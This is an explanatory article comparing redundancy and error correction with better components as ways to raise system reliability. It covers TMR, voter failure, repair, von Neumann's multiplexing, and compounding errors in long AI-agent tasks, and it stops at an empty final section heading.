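# Redundancy and error correction versus better components as ways to make systems more reliable

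## What a nine of reliability is, and two ways to add one

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and how to make them fail less often. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) describes a system as a set of interacting components, each of which may itself be a system. A component can be a relay, a chip, a program or a single call to a language model, and all of these sometimes give a wrong result. To make the whole system fail less often, a designer can use components that fail less often, or use more of the same components so that the working ones make up for the faulty ones. The second approach is called redundancy, which means using more parts, bits or attempts than a fault-free system would need.

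Redundancy is older than the electronic computer. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace it to Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner advised giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers" (then people who calculated for a living), preferably using different methods. The first electronic machines had rather unreliable parts, so their builders duplicated or triplicated the circuits and compared the results. The theory of redundancy dates from about the same time. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's result. He then asked how unreliable the parts could be before the method stopped working.

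### Failure probability and nines

The failure probability of a component, ε, is the chance that it gives a wrong result on one operation. A component with ε = 0.01 is right 99% of the time. Since the differences that matter lie very close to 100%, engineers often count nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in failure probability. For values in between, the number of nines is −log₁₀(ε), so 99.5% is about 2.3 nines. Counting nines makes it easier to see that going from 99% to 99.9% removes a larger share of failures (nine in ten) than going from 50% to 90% (four in five).

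Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by VentureBeat, says that a demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, the effort of improving a component grows in proportion to the number of nines, and the last tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the first.

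A number of nines means little unless we know what it measures. Five nines of availability for an online service means about five minutes of downtime a year, while five nines per operation means one wrong result in 100,000. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask that any reliability claim include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Some writers also define reliability more broadly than as a probability of success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes four dimensions from safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Nines measure only the success rate, so a system could have many of them and still score badly on any of these dimensions.

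A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a broken wire or a flaw in a program. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong because of the fault. A failure occurs when the error reaches the user. Redundancy keeps an error from becoming a system failure, so the system still delivers the right result when a component inside it fails.

### Why long tasks need many nines

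Two failures are independent when knowing that one part has failed does not change the chance that the other fails. In that case the probabilities multiply. If a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each fails independently with probability ε, then the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which for small ε is close to e^(−nε). Engineers know this as the series model. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, gives its two conditions: the parts are independent, and the first failure brings down the system.

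If a process has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable (two nines), the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of an error-free run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (one nine) | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% (two nines) | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
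| 99.99% (four nines) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% (five nines) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A task ten times longer needs one more nine of reliability per step to keep the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest task a component can handle as H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step and s is the success rate wanted for the whole task. At p = 0.99, a component can go 69 steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half. At p = 0.999, it can go 693, so a small gain in p near the top of the scale allows a much longer task. A million-step task that must succeed 99% of the time still needs an error rate per step, ε, of about 0.00000001, which is eight nines.

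The question arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in a long series of actions, such as searches, file edits and calls to other software. Each action can go wrong, and later actions build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) argues that an error rate that would go unnoticed on a test of short questions can therefore make failure on a long task nearly certain.

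Real agents may not follow the formula. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task where almost the only possible errors were in execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models answered directly, without intermediate reasoning. All but the smallest were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The error rate per step rose as the task went on, and when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. For such models, the chain formula is too optimistic if it uses the error rate of the first step. The "thinking" models of 2025, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this sensitivity to their own past mistakes.

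Dependence between steps can also help. If failures cluster, so that some runs go badly wrong and others have no trouble, more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts. Suppose that half of all runs never fail and the other half fail on 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs now finish without an error, compared with the 37% the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds this pattern, with runs either fine or catastrophically derailed, and calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The formula therefore seems useful as a baseline for comparing designs, but poor at forecasting how any particular agent will perform.

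### Two routes through the same hundred steps

For the 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time instead of 37%, (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ must equal 0.99, which gives ε ≈ 0.0001. A designer using better components to reach this target must make each step a hundred times less likely to fail, which adds two nines to each step's reliability.

The redundancy route keeps the component at ε = 0.01. The designer runs each step three times and sends the results to a voter, which passes on the most common one. The step now fails only if at least two of the three copies are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and each fails together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the step fails with probability of about 0.0003. A task of 100 steps then succeeds 97% of the time, which is a large gain but still misses the target. With five copies, at least three must be wrong for the step to fail. There are ten ways to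 choose the three, each with probability 0.000001, so a step fails about once in 100,000 times and the whole task succeeds 99.9% of the time.

| Design | Component runs | Failure per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, ε = 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 37% |
| Better component, ε = 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Three copies and a vote, ε = 0.01 | 300 | 0.0003 | 97% |
| Five copies and a vote, ε = 0.01 | 500 | 0.00001 | 99.9% |
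| Three copies and a vote, ε = 0.001 | 300 | 0.000003 | 99.97% |

On paper, redundancy is cheap, because it adds three nines per step for five times the running cost and doesn't require inventing a better component. The last row combines the two routes. Three copies of a component with one more nine do better than five copies of the original, because the vote roughly squares the failure probability, so each nine added to the component becomes two nines after the vote. A designer who can do some of both will often do better than one who puts everything into copies.

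### What the redundancy figures assume

The figures for three and five copies rest on four assumptions, and none of them is automatic.

Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 is valid only if the copies fail independently, meaning that one copy's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. If the copies always fail together, three are no more reliable than one, and the task is back at 37%. PTC's *Product Rule*, a software vendor's guide for practitioners, points out that parts that fail together make a chain more reliable than the product of the probabilities suggests, but a redundant group less reliable. Identical copies can be a reasonable choice against physical breakdown, since hardware tends to wear out piece by piece, but they all share any flaw in the design. The same concern applies to AI. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model failed together too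 often for simple multiplication to be valid.

Von Neumann observed that a system cannot be more reliable than the last component, which produces its final output. In the example, that component is the voter. If it made a mistake once in 1,000 steps, the whole task's success rate could not exceed about 90%, however many copies were used. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly treat fault tolerance as recursive: the mechanisms that protect the system need protection themselves, for instance by using several voters instead of one.

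The voter must also be able to compare the answers. This is trivial for a wire that carries a 0 or a 1. But two correct programs or paragraphs may not share a single line, and a voter that looks for identical text would count them as disagreeing. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They avoided this problem by splitting a puzzle into single moves and requiring exact matches between them. They suggest that a classifier could instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though this would add another part that can fail.

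Finally, each copy must be right more often than wrong, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the copies have. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time and there are only two possible answers, a vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more copies makes it worse. The condition is looser when many answers are possible and the most common one wins. Meyerson and colleagues require that a correct answer be likely to come up and that no single wrong answer be more likely. Mistakes do little harm under that rule if they are spread across many answers, unless one wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

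### Masking, repairing, retrying and preventing

Voting is one of several ways to keep a component's mistake from reaching the user. These methods differ in the information they require about the mistake.

A voter masks an error by passing on the majority's answer, without having to establish that anything went wrong, or where. Masking is quick, but Avižienis and colleagues warn that it can hide a gradual loss of protection. Suppose one of three copies breaks permanently and always gives the wrong answer. The voter still gives the right answer, but only when both remaining copies are right, so each step now fails about 2% of the time and the 100-step task succeeds 13% of the time, which is worse than a single working copy with no voter. Practical systems therefore usually combine masking with some way to detect the broken part.

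With an error-correcting code, the sender or storage device adds extra symbols computed from the data. If only a few symbols are corrupted, the receiver can work out which ones and restore them, whereas a vote leaves the faulty copy as it was. Avižienis and colleagues classify both voting and error correction as compensation, because in both cases the system already holds enough spare information to recover without repeating the work.

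A retry requires a checker that detects wrong results, so that the system can go back to a saved state, or checkpoint, and run the step again. If a checker in the 100-step example caught every mistake and a second attempt failed independently of the first, a step would fail only if both attempts failed, which has probability 0.0001. The task would reach its 99% target with about 101 component runs, compared with 500 for five-way voting, because only one step in a hundred needs repeating. This saving depends entirely on the checker, and the count leaves out the work of checking. Retries can't fix a wrong result that the checker misses, and some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone by going back to a saved state.

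Prevention stops errors from arising or makes them less frequent. Hardware designers use strict design rules and shielding against radiation, and programmers use disciplined ways of writing software. Prevention needs no voter, no comparison of answers and no assumption that copies fail independently. Some faults survive every effort to prevent them, which is a reason to build systems that tolerate faults as well. Fault tolerance also relies on prevention, because voters and checkers are themselves components whose probability of failure has to be reduced.

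## Majority voting and triple modular redundancy

Engineers call the three-copy vote in the previous section triple modular redundancy (TMR). The copied module can be as small as a single logic gate or as large as a whole computer. The formulas are usually written in terms of the module's reliability, R = 1 − ε, which is its chance of working correctly.

### Two out of three

Assume for now that the voter never fails and that the copies fail independently. The system works if all three copies work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. Any given pair works while the third copy fails with probability R²(1 − R), and there are three pairs. Adding the two cases gives

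R_sys = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

The matching failure probability is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. Whether the vote helps depends on the difference between the system and a single module:

R_sys − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1)

The first two factors are positive for any R between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on the last one. TMR improves reliability if R is above 0.5, has no effect at 0.5 and reduces reliability below it.

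The formula simplifies by counting every double failure as a system failure. If two copies fail in different ways, all three outputs differ and the voter can report that there is no majority. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, describe a worse case, in which two copies give the same wrong answer. The voter then accepts that answer and flags the only working copy for repair. Some double failures do no harm. Suppose the correct output is 0110 and the three copies give 0110, 1110 and 0111. No two outputs match, but a voter that compares them one bit at a time finds a majority for the right value in every position.

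### More copies and the jury theorem

With N copies, where N is odd to rule out ties, the system fails if more than half of the copies fail. The probability is

P(failure) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of N. For small ε the first term dominates, which gives about 3ε² for three copies, 10ε³ for five and 35ε⁴ for seven.

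| Copies | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000000003 |

Each added pair of copies multiplies the failure probability by roughly three to four times ε. A pair therefore adds only about half a nine at ε = 0.1, about one and a half at ε = 0.01, and about two and a half at ε = 0.001. This means a pair adds about five times as many nines when the component already has three nines as when it has one.

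In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

The first half of Condorcet's result can be shown by adding two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can reverse the outcome only if the existing majority is ahead by one vote and both of them vote against it. The probability that they correct a wrong majority is proportional to p^(m+2)(1 − p)^(m+1), and the probability that they overturn a correct one is proportional to p^(m+1)(1 − p)^(m+2). The first is larger by a factor of p/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 whenever p is above one half. The second half of the result follows from the law of large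 numbers, since the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but calls the claim of near-infallibility untenable. Secret ballots keep voters from influencing each other, but voters who share misleading evidence still tend to err together. The table above also assumes independence, and its smallest numbers are the most sensitive to that assumption.

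### When the voter can fail

A system with one voter works only if the voter works and at least two of the copies do. If the voter has reliability R_v,

R_sys = R_v(3R² − 2R³)

TMR is more reliable than a single module only if R_v exceeds 1/(3R − 2R²). Since 3R − 2R² peaks at 9/8 when R = 0.75, a voter with a reliability below 8/9, or about 0.889, makes TMR less reliable than one module, however reliable the module is. *N-Modular Redundancy*, course notes from the University of Houston–Clear Lake, points out that a voter is normally a simple circuit with a reliability close to 1.

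However, the required voter reliability is 8/9 only in the most favorable case, and it rises as the modules improve. At R = 0.99, it is above 0.9903. A voter about as unreliable as a good module cancels the whole benefit, and keeping most of it requires a voter with a failure probability much lower than 3ε². The voter in the earlier example, which fails once in 1,000 steps, raises the failure probability per step from 0.0003 to 0.0013.

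Designers can avoid relying on one voter by using three. Each voter receives the outputs of all three copies and feeds one copy of the next module. All three voters immediately outvote a faulty module. A faulty voter sends a wrong input to one copy of the next module, but the next row of voters rejects that copy's output. According to Florida State University's course notes, also titled *N-Modular Redundancy*, errors spread no further than one stage. For a module reliability of 0.9 and a voter reliability of 0.99, the Houston notes give a system reliability of 0.962 with one voter and 0.972 with three. Perfect voters would also give 0.972, so at these values using three voters removes almost all of the reliability loss caused by voter faults.

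Something still has to combine the last three outputs. Saltzer and Kaashoek would leave this final vote to whoever or whatever uses the result. They give the example of a three-engine airplane, in which two working engines overpower the one that has stopped.

### Why many small votes beat one large vote

Suppose a designer runs the whole 100-step task from the previous section three times and votes once on the final result. A single run succeeds 37% of the time, which is below one half, so the vote lowers the success rate to 30%. Voting after every step also takes 300 component runs but succeeds 97% of the time.

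Lyons and Vanderkulk analyzed this effect in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962) for space and military computers that nobody could service during operation. They aimed for 95% reliability over about a hundred hours, roughly the mean time to failure of systems at the time. An ordinary computer has a 37% chance of lasting that long. They estimated that to reach this target without redundancy, every component would need a mean time to failure twenty times as long.

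Instead, they divided the computer into m equally reliable modules, triplicated each one and placed voters between them. If the original computer has reliability R₀, each module has reliability R₀^(1/m), and with perfect voters the whole system has

R_sys = (3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m

Two faults cause the divided machine to fail only if they strike copies of the same module, whereas faults in any two copies are enough when the machine votes only at the end. If a = −ln R₀, which is 1 in this example, and m is the number of modules, then each module fails with probability about a/m, each group of three with probability about 3(a/m)², and the whole machine with probability about 3a²/m. Doubling the number of modules therefore roughly halves the chance of failure.

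Real voters can fail, which limits the benefit of dividing the machine into more modules. If the voting circuitry for each module fails with probability v, the machine's failure probability becomes about 3m(a/m + v)². This is smallest when a/m = v, meaning each module is about as likely to fail as its voter, and dividing the machine further mainly adds voters. The table applies the formula of Lyons and Vanderkulk to a computer with R₀ = 0.37, on the assumption that larger circuits fail proportionally more often.

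| Modules | Reliability, perfect voters | Reliability, voters at 0.999 | Equipment, relative to one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 30.6% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| 60 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 96.4% | 33 |

With these voters, 67 modules are enough to meet the 95% target, using about 3.2 times the equipment of the original computer. Using the optimum of 1,000 modules would nearly double that equipment. By this calculation, a little over three times as much hardware could replace a twentyfold improvement in every component. Even so, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed redundancy as a supplement to reliable components and simple designs. Better components still help because, by their approximation, the lowest achievable failure probability is 12av, so halving the failure rates of both modules and voters cuts it to a quarter.

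In a real computer, one small part, such as a timing generator, may feed a large number of modules. Putting voters at all of their inputs adds a lot of circuitry to protect that one part. In one worked example, Lyons and Vanderkulk compared this layout with a single set of three voters at the generator's output. Those three voters must be larger because they drive more equipment. Voters at every input were better only if the larger voters were more than about three and a half times as likely to fail as the small ones.

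A designer could also triplicate the generator without its voters, which is better than adding the single set of voters if a generator is more reliable than a voter. But when one of the three generators fails, it disables one copy of every module it feeds, and one more fault among the remaining copies can stop the machine. With generators of equal quality, a single generator driving all the copies is therefore better once the mission exceeds about a fifth of the mean time to failure of the driven modules taken together.

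Lyons and Vanderkulk used an IBM 704 computer to simulate failures in a complete design. Their program made components fail one after another at random, with failures more likely in modules that had higher failure rates. After each failure, it checked whether the simulated machine still worked, and it ended the run when the machine didn't. They used the number of failures in many runs to estimate the machine's reliability over time.

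They tried four TMR versions of a hypothetical computer. The first triplicated every module but left some groups without voters on their outputs. The second replaced those groups with single modules and was less reliable. For the third, they used the formula for the timing generator to decide which groups to keep in triplicate, and this version was more reliable than the first two. The fourth consisted entirely of equal, fully voted groups, without regard to the connections that a real computer needs, so it showed the potential of TMR more than a practical design. The simulation is useful evidence on where to place voters, but it provides little evidence on whether copies in a real machine fail independently, because the program assumed that they do.

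### How long the protection lasts

The formulas so far treat R as fixed, but hardware that nobody repairs becomes less likely to be working as time passes. The simplest model gives each module a constant failure rate λ, so its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. Its reliability after time t is e^(−λt) and its mean life is 1/λ. For TMR with a perfect voter,

R_sys(t) = 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt)

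The two curves cross when a single module's reliability falls to 0.5, at t = ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 of its mean life. TMR is more reliable than a single module before that point and less reliable after it. The TMR system's mean life is the area under its curve, 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ), which is shorter than the 1/λ of a single module.

Saltzer and Kaashoek explain the result with an airplane that has three engines and needs two, where each engine runs for an average of 6,000 hours before failing. The first of the three engines fails after 2,000 hours on average, and one of the remaining two fails after another 3,000. The plane therefore lasts 5,000 hours on average, compared with 6,000 for a single-engine plane. On a six-hour flight, however, the three-engine plane has a reliability of 0.999997, compared with 0.999 for the single-engine plane. On a flight lasting 1.4 times the mean life of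 an engine, the single-engine plane would fail three times in four and the three-engine plane five times in six.

Mean life is therefore a poor way to judge a system that must be very reliable for a short time. In *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, Malaiya (2020) compares how long each design stays above 95% reliability. A single module with a mean life of one year does so for about 19 days, and a TMR group of such modules does so for about 53 days.

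Adding more copies doesn't remove the limit. As N grows, the mean life of a majority-voted group falls toward 0.69/λ, because the group stops working once about half of its copies have failed. A group that could continue down to its last working copy would have a longer mean life, (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/λ. But this sum grows only with the logarithm of N, so the number of copies needed grows exponentially with the mean life. Such a group also needs copies that can detect their own failures, since a voter can't determine which of two disagreeing copies is right. By comparison, halving a component's failure rate doubles its mean life. Better components therefore have a clear advantage on long missions without repair.

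### Repair, spares and resynchronization

If someone can replace a failed copy, the group stops working only when a second copy fails before the replacement is ready. Write T for the mean life of a copy and r for the mean repair time, with r much shorter than T. The first failure comes after T/3 on average. The chance that one of the other two copies fails during the repair is about 2r/T, so the group survives about T/(2r) such episodes before one is fatal. Multiplying gives

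mean life with repair ≈ T²/(6r)

If a mechanic could replace an airplane engine in flight in one hour, the three-engine plane's mean life would rise from 5,000 hours to 6 million. In a more realistic example, Saltzer and Kaashoek consider three disks that hold the same data, each with a mean life of five years and a replacement time of ten hours. The formula gives the data a mean life of 3,650 years.

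They warn against trusting the formula's result. Disks from one batch can share a manufacturing fault, and a single earthquake can destroy all three disks. Both old disks and new ones in their first weeks fail more often than the formula assumes. A technician may also replace the wrong disk or forget to copy the data. Repair helps least on short missions, because a second failure is already unlikely.

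Many hardware errors are transient, meaning that a circuit gives a wrong result once and then works normally. If the circuit keeps no data between operations, the next cycle acts as an instant repair. Saltzer and Kaashoek consider an arithmetic unit that performs a billion operations a second and makes an error every ten seconds. They calculate that three such units, with a vote after every operation, would go about 500 years between failures. However, the failure rate grows with the square of the error rate, so if errors are twenty times as common as expected, the system fails four hundred times as often, or about once a year.

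A machine that nobody can reach for repairs can carry its own spares. NASA describes an experimental self-test-and-repair computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that kept unpowered spares of its subsystems and used them to replace units with permanent faults. Spares can also back up a TMR group, but the circuitry that detects a bad copy and switches in a new one can fail too. For modules with a reliability of 0.9 and switching circuitry a hundredth as complex as a module, Malaiya's formula gives the group a reliability of 0.969 with no spare and 0.992 with one, and further spares change little.

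Removing a permanently broken copy from the vote helps even when there is no spare to replace it. If one of four computers fails and keeps its vote, a second failure that produces the same wrong answer creates a two-against-two tie. According to the Florida State notes, astronauts on the Space Shuttle could disconnect a faulty computer to prevent such a tie.

A copy that has recovered from a transient error can rejoin the vote only after its memory matches that of the other copies. This is harder for a computer than for an arithmetic unit, because one wrong value in memory can affect everything the computer does afterward. Copying a large memory takes time, and many operating systems don't perform the same operations in exactly the same order on every machine.

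### The triplicated computer of 1979

*Recovery from Soft Errors in Triplicated Computer Systems Operating in Lock-Step* (Koenig and Holt, 1979) describes an attempt at resynchronization at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The intended application needed a mean time between failures of five years. The researchers ran three commercial single-board microcomputers with identical programs from one clock, so all three performed the same instruction at the same moment. A comparator checked their outputs every clock cycle, disconnected any computer that disagreed with the other two, and recorded which one it was.

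The program regularly read this record. If it found an error, it restarted all three computers together. One of the good computers then copied its memory to the faulty one, while the third ran filler instructions that took the same number of clock cycles, so all three finished at the same time. The faulty computer then rejoined the vote. The researchers tested the recovery by briefly short-circuiting data lines and producing electric arcs a few centimeters long near the machines.

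In more than sixty days of running time, Koenig and Holt saw three failures that they had not caused. One disturbed the format of the display, which was not part of the triplicated system. Another left one computer halted until an operator reset it. The third was a transient error from which the system recovered automatically.

The experiment showed that ordinary hardware could run in step and repair its own memory without complicated software, but it gives much weaker evidence about reliability. Sixty days is short compared with the target of five years, and only one naturally occurring error tested the recovery. The comparator checked just one line of each computer's data connection, and the researchers did not try to measure how much longer the system ran than a single computer would have. The three machines shared one clock and one reset circuit, so a fault in either could have stopped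 all three.

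## Von Neumann's multiplexing and the threshold for unreliable parts

In the calculations for triplicated computers, the voters were assumed to fail less often than the modules they protect. In his 1952 lectures, von Neumann considered the harder case in which the voters are made from the same unreliable parts as everything else. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), compared this problem to the question of who will watch the watchman. If the voters are unreliable, the designer has to vote on their votes, and then vote again on those results.

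Von Neumann's basic parts, which he called organs, correspond to modern logic gates. Each takes a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces one output. In his model, each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the rest of the network. Without correction, a long chain of such gates gradually loses its information. His example was a memory circuit that keeps a value by feeding its output back into its input. After s cycles, the chance that it still holds the right value is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. For ε = 0.005, this is 68% after 100 cycles and barely above 50% after 1,000.

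Repeated voting can stop errors from building up, but an ordinary network still fails with probability at least ε because its last gate fails with probability ε. Getting below ε requires a different design, which von Neumann called multiplexing.

### Voting with unreliable voters

Suppose three lines should carry the same value, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A perfect majority gate would give a wrong output with probability 3η² − 2η³, as in triple modular redundancy. A gate that sometimes fails gives a wrong output in two cases: the majority is wrong and the gate works, or the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding these gives

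η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where η* is the chance that the output is wrong. Three such outputs, from separate copies of the circuit, can feed another majority gate, so the formula applies again with η* in place of η. The table starts with lines that are wrong 30% of the time.

| Rounds of voting | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
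| 2 | 13.3% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| Many | 1.03% | 10.7% | 50% |

With good gates, a few rounds remove nearly all the errors on the incoming lines. The remaining error rate is slightly above ε, because the last gate adds its own failures. If gates fail 20% of the time, each round raises the error rate until the output is correct only half the time.

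The change from one behavior to the other occurs at ε = 1/6. Suppose the lines are only slightly better than a coin flip, so that η = ½ − d for some small d. A perfect vote multiplies the advantage d by 1.5, while the gate's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means ε must be below 1/6. Von Neumann found the same limit by solving η* = η. One solution is always ½. The other two are

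η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

and they are real and different from ½ only if ε is below 1/6. The smaller one is the level at which errors settle. Any starting error below one half leads to it, so the voting system eventually forgets how bad its inputs were.

### From a voting rule to a working computer

The formula applies when all three inputs should agree. Most gates in a computer combine different signals, and a single wrong input can make their output wrong. If such a gate has three inputs, each with error η, its output error can be as high as ε + 3η, so errors accumulate unless voting removes them between operations.

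To prove that this works for any network without feedback loops, von Neumann put a round of voting in front of every working gate. The designer builds three copies of the network up to that gate and votes on each signal that the gate needs. If η₁ is the highest error allowed on any line, the vote and the working gate together must not exceed it:

ε + 3[ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³)] ≤ η₁

This has a useful solution only if ε is below about 0.0073. At that limit the final error is 6%, and reducing it to 2% requires gates with ε = 0.0041. The limit is over twenty times stricter than ε < 1/6 because one round of voting must correct all the errors that a working gate may introduce. Von Neumann noted that more voting at each step would relax the 0.0073 limit but not the 1/6 limit.

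This design is useless in practice because it needs too many components. Each extra level of depth requires three copies of everything before it, so a network whose longest chain has μ gates grows by a factor of about 3^μ. For μ = 160, which von Neumann did not think excessive for an ordinary calculation, the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶. He noted that this was somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

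### How multiplexing works

Multiplexing replaces each line with a bundle of N lines and keeps the signal in bundles all the way to the output. A bundle represents a 1 if at least 93% of its lines carry a 1, and a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Von Neumann found the 7% level most favorable for the gate he analyzed, the Sheffer stroke, now known as NAND. It outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can implement any logical function.

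Each gate of the original network becomes an executive organ, which is a row of N NAND gates. Each NAND gate takes one line from each of the two input bundles. Suppose both bundles represent a 1, with 93% of their lines correct. The output bundle should represent a 0, but only 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5%, of the gates receive two 1s. Even if every gate works, 13.5% of the output lines are wrong, which is roughly the sum of the two bundles' error rates and exceeds the 7% limit.

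A restoring organ then brings the bundle back within the limit. It consists of two more rows of N NAND gates. Before each row, every line splits in two, and each gate receives two of the branches. In the first row, a gate outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are wrong, which happens with probability 0.135², or 1.8%. The other 98.2% of the gates output 1. In the second row, 0.982², or 96.4%, of the gates receive two 1s and output 0. This leaves 3.6% of the lines wrong, which is low enough for the next operation.

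This calculation requires errors in a gate's two inputs to be independent. If a gate received both branches of the same line, it would invert that line and pass on any error. Von Neumann therefore placed a random permutation before each row, which rewires the branches of one line to different gates.

The restoring organ removes fewer errors when the gates themselves can fail. By von Neumann's equations, the average share of wrong lines after restoring is 3.6% with perfect gates, 5.2% when each gate fails with probability ε = 0.005, and 7% at ε = 0.0107. When ε is 0.0107 or higher, adding lines to the bundle cannot bring the risk of malfunction below a fixed level.

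Below the limit, larger bundles help because the share of wrong lines varies less around its average, with a spread proportional to 1/√N. For ε = 0.005, the chance of malfunction is approximately the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than 0.062√N standard deviations above its mean. The table gives von Neumann's figures and those that the editor of a 2010 edition recalculated from the same formula.

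| Lines per bundle | Malfunction, von Neumann | Malfunction, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 3,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00037 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, more often than a single gate, which fails 0.5% of the time. By the same formula, a bundle needs about 1,700 lines to match a single gate. In the lower part of the table, each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about 1,200 more lines. Each line uses three gates, one in the executive row and two in the restoring rows, so each reduction adds about 3,600 gates for every gate in the original design.

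No single gate determines the output of a multiplexed machine, so its error can be smaller than ε. But if one gate has to turn the final bundle into a single line, the error again can't be smaller than ε.

### A computer with 2,500 tubes

Von Neumann applied the method to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds on average. In eight hours the tubes perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. For the machine to average one error in that time, each multiplexed operation can have a failure probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the tubes fail once in 200 operations, reaching that level requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Increasing the bundles by 25%, to 17,500 lines, makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

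With three gates per line, bundles of 14,000 lines would increase the number of tubes from 2,500 to about 105 million. Without multiplexing, each tube would have to meet the thirteen-nines requirement on its own. Von Neumann concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the components of his day, though perhaps not with those of the future. For the human nervous system, he assumed 10¹³ basic parts and one serious error in 10,000 years, which required bundles of about 28,000 lines, only twice as many as for the computer. He thought numbers of this size were reasonable for parts as small as nerve cells, but he doubted that the brain follows such a rigid plan.

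Better components made the question less urgent. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled working on repeated majority voting with Keith Brueckner before von Neumann's lectures, in an interview recorded in 1997 (Web of Stories, *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*). Von Neumann had advised them as a consultant, and he thanked both men in his lectures. Gell-Mann said that the practical motive disappeared when extremely reliable transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), from Bell Labs, warned that improving every block of a large digital system might be uneconomical, and proposed adding some redundancy instead.

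### Von Neumann's doubts about his assumptions

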